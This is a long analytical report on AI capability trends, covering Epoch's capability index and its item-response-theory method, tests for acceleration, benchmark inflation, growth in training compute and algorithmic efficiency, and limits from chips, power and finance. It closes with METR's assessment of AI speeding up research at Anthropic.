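Faster progress accounts for part of the change. Ability on Epoch's index has grown about 2.3 times as fast since late 2024 as in the period before, which would cut 42 months to about 18. FrontierMath took close to that long, but ARC-AGI-3 took a third of that time. Test conditions may also have contributed. MindStudio points out that OpenAI ran Astra through an adapter that carried the model's reasoning over from one step to the next, whereas the older models on the same chart worked under less favourable conditions.

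The table also exaggerates the trend, as comparisons of completed adoptions do, because it can include a test published in 2026 only if models beat it within months. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks, is missing because Astra scored only about 58%. The four cases are good evidence that some hard tests now last less than a year, but we can't use them to estimate the average lifetime of a new test.

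### How an index joins different tests

Once a test is saturated, researchers need a way to connect its results with those from harder tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The formula above is the theory's standard form.

Suppose model A takes an easy test and a hard one, while model B takes only the hard one.

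| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% |
| Model B | Not taken | 27% |

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model's ability and a test's difficulty:

θ − b = log(p / (1 − p)) / a

If a is 0.2 for both tests, model A's ability is 5 points above the easy test's difficulty and 15 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points more difficult. Model B's ability is 5 points below the hard test's difficulty, which is 10 points higher than model A's ability and 15 points above the easy test's difficulty. Model B should therefore score about 95% on the easy test, which it never took.

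In practice, Epoch estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from many models and benchmarks, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The example's discrimination of 0.2 is realistic. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Given their positions on the index, these scores imply a discrimination of about 0.23.

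The formula uses only the distance between ability and difficulty, so the numbering of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 at about 126. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum. Anthropic tracks its own models with an internal version of the index.

### What a straight line on the index means

The statistical model behind the index includes no dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time. The straight line is therefore an empirical finding, as it was for METR's horizons, but the units of capability depend on the formula chosen.

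The same model can be written with a different measure of ability, A = e^θ, and of difficulty, B = e^b:

p = A^a / (A^a + B^a)

This version predicts the same score as the original for each model on each test, but A grows exponentially when θ rises linearly. As with METR's data, whether the index shows linear or exponential growth therefore depends on the choice of units.

More concrete quantities, such as the odds of a correct answer, do have a definite growth pattern. With a discrimination of 0.2, a gain of 14 index points multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by about 16. If a model gains a steady 14 points a year, those odds therefore grow exponentially, at least until the test is saturated.

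METR's time horizon gives a similar result. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is METR's estimate for the trend since 2023. The same rule also works for the later gain of 16 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals 3.2 doublings, enough to take the horizon from 320 minutes to about 49 hours, close to the working week reported in November.

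Benchmark scores and combined indices agree, but they are less independent than they look. Developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that raise scores on both, and people who build tests tend to choose problems that current models can almost solve. A change in either practice could move both measures.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, using four measures:

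- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several tests, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of a US school competition
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is the time in years since its first observation.

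| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning and for non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional bend | Two joined lines, if the data justify a bend | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises, but more and more gently |
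| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The second measure is already a logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means its doubling time keeps getting shorter.

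Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to only the early models, predicted the scores of the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated. For the ECI, the first round used models released up to June 2024. The main measure was the typical size of the errors in predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve ranked first.

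Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, treating reasoning and non-reasoning models separately gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves in which progress continually speeds up did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

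As with METR's horizons, this leaves open whether progress switched once to a faster pace or is still accelerating. Epoch already knew that progress had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared when it chose the reasoning split, so the split's success is weaker evidence than the success of a curve chosen beforehand.

The timing of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the ECI accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and that METR's horizon accelerated in October 2024. It estimated that the ECI's pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, using data back to December 2021, but Epoch AI described the data from before 2023 as highly uncertain. The September 2026 update, which uses only models from 2023 onwards, gives 6 and 14 points a year. When OpenAI launched o1-mini in September 2024, the trend line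 for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace of 6 points a year.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions as restricted as WeirdML's, where models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The data may also be too limited to reveal a change, since they cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

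Epoch warns that the measures showing acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check, such as judging a legal argument, and Epoch's study includes no measure that could show whether it has.

### How far could inflated scores explain the rise?

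Benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in general ability. One cause is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train models on tasks very similar to those in the test, or report only favourable results.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the first problem in 2024. They wrote about 1,000 new questions to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. The worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the originals.

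Training towards a test can have a much larger effect. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, which let the company publish the score of a strong one. Epoch leaves such rankings out of its index.

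A model can get a perfect score on one benchmark without having mastered the subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous leading model. But it scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, an established test of the same skill. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected the ExploitBench results, so it built another version of that benchmark using flaws from the previous three months.

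Constant inflation of test scores would not change the slope of the index. With a discrimination of 0.2, inflating the score on every test from 50% to 58% adds 1.6 index points, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The same 8 percentage points between 90% and 98% would add 8.5 index points, which is one reason nearly saturated tests are a poor guide to ability. To account for the whole difference between 6 and 14 points a year, inflation would have had to grow by about 14 index points between September 2024 and June 2026, enough to turn a true score of 50% into 94%.

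Contamination on the scale that Zhang's team found is far too small to explain the acceleration. Training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain is a more plausible explanation for part of it, and the WeirdML result is consistent with this. A model trained on thousands of mathematics problems does get better at mathematics, but its index score may overstate how much it has improved elsewhere.

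Epoch reduces the effect of selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether flattering or not. It cannot remove the effect of developers training their models towards the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than their scores suggest.

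### The index since April 2026

The April study ended before several large releases. The table compares later record scores with the straight line that Epoch fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 and then extended.

| Model | Release | ECI | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About 165.5 |
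| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 (new scoring method) | About 168 |

Astra's score, which Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, fell almost exactly on the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above it. At 14 points a year, a 6-point lead equals about five months of progress. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call the jump notable and say that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they add that the score is "just one data point".

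Part of the lead may also come from a change in method. Days before the release, Epoch switched to a Bayesian calculation. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, but Astra's published score rose from 166 to 169. If the switch also added three points to Fable 5.2's score, removing them would shrink its lead over the old trend line from six points to three. Even without that correction, Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the upper edge of Epoch's 90% range for the next record model (about 164 to 174). If the trend had not changed, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty.

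Perfect scores are another problem because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. A perfect score would imply infinite ability unless the researchers replace it with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends on the replacement they choose. On a single test with a discrimination (slope) of 0.2, a perfect score places a model 23 points above the test's difficulty if it is recorded as 99%, and 35 points above if it is recorded as 99.9%. Results from other tests reduce this effect, but the problem grows as the leading models saturate more tests.

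Progress since April has therefore been at least as fast as before, and a second acceleration is possible but unproven. A gap between releases can easily be mistaken for a slowdown. In Epoch's data to mid-August, no model had beaten Fable 5's June record, and the trend line had risen two points above it. A few weeks later, Astra's score was back on the trend.

A single index also hides uneven progress. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The choice of tests can even determine whether a new model looks better than its predecessor. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but made significant gains on its index for coding agents. Artificial Analysis (2026)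 also found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model gives false answers instead of admitting ignorance, had fallen from 92% to 51%, but that its presentation of work on long office projects had worsened.

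## What has driven the growth, and how long can those inputs keep growing?

AI has improved because developers train models with more computing power every year and get more capability out of each unit of it. Neither trend has yet slowed enough to slow progress in capability. Growth in computing power will probably meet physical and financial limits before the end of the decade, and estimates of efficiency gains are too uncertain to show whether those gains could compensate for slower growth in computing power.

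### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Training compute for notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled about every six months since, according to Our World in Data figures republished by Human Progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

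Three other Epoch measurements give a rough idea of where this growth comes from. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips now do more work per watt. Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

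| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| More chips (measured by the power they draw) | 2.3 times |
| Better chips (more computing per watt) | 1.43 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times |
| All three multiplied | 4.6 times |

Power use is an imperfect measure of the number of chips because newer chips each draw more power. An earlier Epoch study of AI supercomputers, summarised in the newsletter Superintelligence, counted the chips directly. It found that their number grew 1.6 times a year, while total computing performance grew 2.5 times a year.

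Epoch estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by a factor of 1.49. Together, these mean that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of this growth.

The fivefold trend is less certain for the newest models, because companies have published little about them. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run in November 2026 would have used more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth has also been uneven. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on later stages of training, using a smaller model.

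A company's total compute may be a better guide than its final training runs, which make up only a small share of what developers spend on computing for research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth each year.

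### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms or better training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If new methods need only a third of the compute, a data centre is in effect three times as large. Researchers multiply training compute by this efficiency gain to get effective compute.

Estimates of the gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, ranging from about 2.8 to four times a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates only 1.6 times a year with training data and model size held fixed. A much higher estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. Latecomers can lower that minimum by training on the output of stronger models, so it may be a poor measure of how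 fast the leaders improve.

After reviewing the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimated a growth rate of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of two to 50. Estimating this rate requires the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a long record of capability. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times lower.

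It is also unclear what produced the efficiency gain. At a tenfold gain each year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the difference. An early example was DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

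The other likely explanation is that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Frontier models use billions of times more compute than either run, so extending the result to them is speculative. If it holds, part of the measured progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs and would slow if their growth slowed.

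With training compute growing fivefold a year, the choice of efficiency estimate makes a large difference to effective compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time | Share due to training compute (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 8 times | 4 months | 77% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 months | 59% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2.1 months | 41% |
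| 60 times | 300 times | 1.5 months | 28% |

If training compute stopped growing but efficiency still improved threefold a year, effective compute would double every seven and a half months instead of every three months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes researchers could keep finding improvements without testing them on ever-larger training runs.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text, averaged over a large sample. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the compute used:

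L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The measured exponent α was 0.050. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and reports that nearly every study using this formula gets about the same value.

This regularity helps a company decide whether to pay for a large training run. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the same formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of only 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, which would take about eight and a half years if compute grew fivefold a year.

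The 11% is a reduction in total loss, part of which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The avoidable part falls by a larger percentage. If a model's loss is 3.0 and 1.7 of that is unavoidable, cutting the total by 11% reduces the avoidable part from 1.3 to 0.97, or by about a quarter. Returns still diminish, because each further tenfold increase in compute removes only a fraction of the remaining avoidable loss.

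Steady progress down this curve needs exponentially growing inputs. By the end of its second year, a data centre of fixed size has supplied twice as much compute as it had by the end of its first. The next doubling takes two more years, and the one after that takes four. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes the same point using an exponent of 0.063 for the avoidable loss, which means each doubling of effective compute removes about 4% of that loss. Developers can get these doublings from new hardware or better methods.

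### What a small fall in loss is worth

None of this shows that usefulness has diminishing returns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume a constant failure rate, as Ord's half-life model does, but per step instead of per minute. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

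At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point, while task length would grow tenfold.

To test how far models could get in practice, the researchers gave them a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models avoided this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

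Compounding alone cannot explain the growth in METR's time horizon, however. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon by 12%. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year while effective compute grew perhaps 15-fold, so the horizon became about 2.8 times as long for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The mistakes that ruin long tasks must therefore have become rarer much faster than the average loss fell, which makes loss a poor guide to how much more useful the next model will be.

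### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Efficiency gains also make existing capabilities cheaper to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens (fragments of text) that each model used to complete a benchmark. This gives the cost of the whole test, which matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use far more tokens. They then fitted

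log(price) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p)) − c · t

where p is the benchmark score and t is time in years. For a given score, the price falls by a factor of e^c each year. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The average for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it rests on only 19 models. Including models that were never good value roughly halves the rate of decline. The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest band of science scores to 31 for the highest. Earlier studies reported an even wider range, and one estimated that the price per token fell by a factor of ten to 1,000 a year.

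Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices.

The cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks, by contrast, rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per answer. A capability can thus be expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later, so estimates of how quickly AI can spread will differ greatly depending on which price is used.

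### Was the faster trend a one-off?

Capability has grown faster since 2024, around the time developers started to rely on reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord makes the most specific argument that this pace cannot last. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times over while barely increasing the total. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, each further multiplication adds substantially to the total.

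The table shows four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, with pre-training held constant. The last column shows how long each increase would take a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | Under 1 month |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 4.5 months |
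| From 100% to 10 times | 5.5 times | 13 months |
| From 10 times to 100 times | 9.2 times | 17 months |

OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1, with ten times as much of this training. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the 100% mark in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained.

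Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives a poor return on compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer each question raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord concluded that most of the recent gains came from using more compute to answer each question. Customers pay for that compute every time they use the model, whereas a company pays for training once.

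Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making long reasoning productive, but disputes how much this implies. The figure of 10,000 relies on slopes estimated from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. The slope can change with the training method. In a separate, smaller-scale study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one. The extra cost of answering is also temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 achieved about the same score with five million tokens, at about a third of the cost.

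The table's arithmetic still holds despite these objections, because no budget can grow tenfold every few months for long. But the objections weaken the inference that capability will grow more slowly once compute for reinforcement learning does. Better training tasks and methods could keep capability rising at the same speed even if compute for reinforcement learning grew only as fast as total compute.

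### Chips, electricity and money

The other argument for a slowdown is that OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their total compute faster than the world adds chips. They have done so partly by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch estimated that the two together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

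Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Longer training runs will stop helping too. Methods and hardware improve so quickly that a run of more than about nine months is probably wasteful, because the developer would do better to start later with newer methods and hardware. On current trends, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from five times a year to 3.6 times unless developers added chips faster.

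Electricity limits where and how quickly companies can build data centres, but it has not yet stopped the trend. Epoch finds that builders can finish a gigawatt data centre in about two years, and the largest sites now approach that size. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from one gigawatt in late 2026, it would reach about 28 gigawatts four years later. All the AI computing in the world today draws tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York state. Developers can spread a training run over several sites to reduce the power needed at each one, but this doesn't reduce the total.

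Money looks like the harder limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute grows fivefold a year until 2030, training runs could be about 3,000 times larger than today's. If costs rise 3.5 times a year, a $1 billion run in 2026 would be followed by a $150 billion run in 2030. Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, worldwide spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI has by then begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

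Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown faster than the cost of computing has fallen, so total spending keeps rising. In June 2026, Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing or savings.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for the largest protected loan. This is good evidence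 that finance was not the immediate limit in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2029, because lenders are assuming that revenue will keep growing, and a downturn would hurt both the customers and any supplier that guarantees their debts.

Training data may run short as well. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that developers will by then have used up the natural text available for pre-training. On this view, repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years. Reinforcement learning instead needs problems with checkable answers, and developers may struggle to find or write enough varied ones.

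### What a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a forecast. In their model, a company's compute raises capability in two ways: it pays for larger training runs, and it pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then

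growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with c constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, where the algorithms were the same and only the compute varied. The horizon followed a power of compute fairly closely over four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

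They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

The forecast assumes that c stays constant, but recent trends are evidence against this. Since 2023, the horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, with no matching acceleration in compute. Starting from the working-week horizon reported in November 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 if it doubles every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. The forecast gives 2029 even without a slowdown in compute. It also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck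 in research, which rules out a large contribution from AI researchers. A slowdown in compute would still matter, but its effect is much harder to predict than a single constant suggests.

### Predictions of a slowdown, checked against 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that compute for reinforcement learning would catch up with the largest training budgets, perhaps within a year. That compute's growth would then slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. If xAI's chart is accurate, its reinforcement learning compute caught up quickly. There is no public figure for the other leading companies in 2026.

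Capability growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Epoch's index was still rising by 14 points a year and METR's time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year. Under the table's assumptions, a company that reached the 100% mark in mid-2025 would have managed only one more tenfold increase by late summer 2026. If the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning had been the only cause of the faster trend, progress should have slowed by then.

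Ord's narrower prediction, that cheap increases in reinforcement learning were almost over, may still be correct. Companies may have kept up the pace by spending more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Better methods may also have helped, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without figures that the companies keep private.

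The predictions based on chips, electricity and finance mostly concern 2027 and later, so the past two years neither confirm nor refute them. The leading developers kept expanding after growth in new chip capacity fell in 2024, but partly by increasing their share of the total, which cannot exceed 100%.

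## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI now helps researchers find better methods, which can keep capability rising when compute grows more slowly. Progress at Anthropic, where METR had unusually close access in 2026, sped up markedly after October 2025, and AI is probably one of the main causes. It is much less certain that this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups and turn exponential growth into superexponential growth.

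### Three links in a loop

Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026):

1. **Capability to labour.** More capable models do more of the research work, or do it better.
2. **Labour to effort.** The extra labour adds to total research effort, which also includes the compute used for experiments.
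3. **Effort to capability.** More effort yields better methods and so more capable models.

Davidson's main question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate even if compute stays fixed. A simple model shows what that would take. Let E be a model's score on a capability index such as Epoch's, where a steady rise goes with exponential growth in the time horizon. Suppose that research labour doubles with every m points, that effort grows as labour to the power a, and that the effort needed for one more point doubles every n points. Then

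pace of progress ∝ 2^((a/m − 1/n) · E)

If a/m is larger than 1/n, each gain brings the next one sooner and growth becomes superexponential, which Davidson calls an intelligence explosion. If a/m is smaller, progress slows even as AI does more of the research. When a is one half, an intelligence explosion requires labour to double more than twice in the time it takes ideas to become twice as hard to find. AI can therefore make research much faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

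### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

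METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
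| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier pace. The figure is lower when other developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

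METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% figure is a judgment by people who saw the data. The index figures are easier to examine, because METR was able to publish a chart of them.

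### A jump, a late start or a loop?

Critics have read that chart in other ways. A single large model, Claude Mythos Preview, may have caused a one-time rise in the index in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If the rise came only from Anthropic using more compute on one model than its trend implied, the pace should fall back afterwards.

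Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but notes that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The data could still fit a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart this way, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research raised the ratio to 1.69. If AI caused 80% of this smaller acceleration, it made progress about 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times.

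A second alternative explanation is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace increased by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, but the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. Perhaps Anthropic was just later to train its models to reason at scale.

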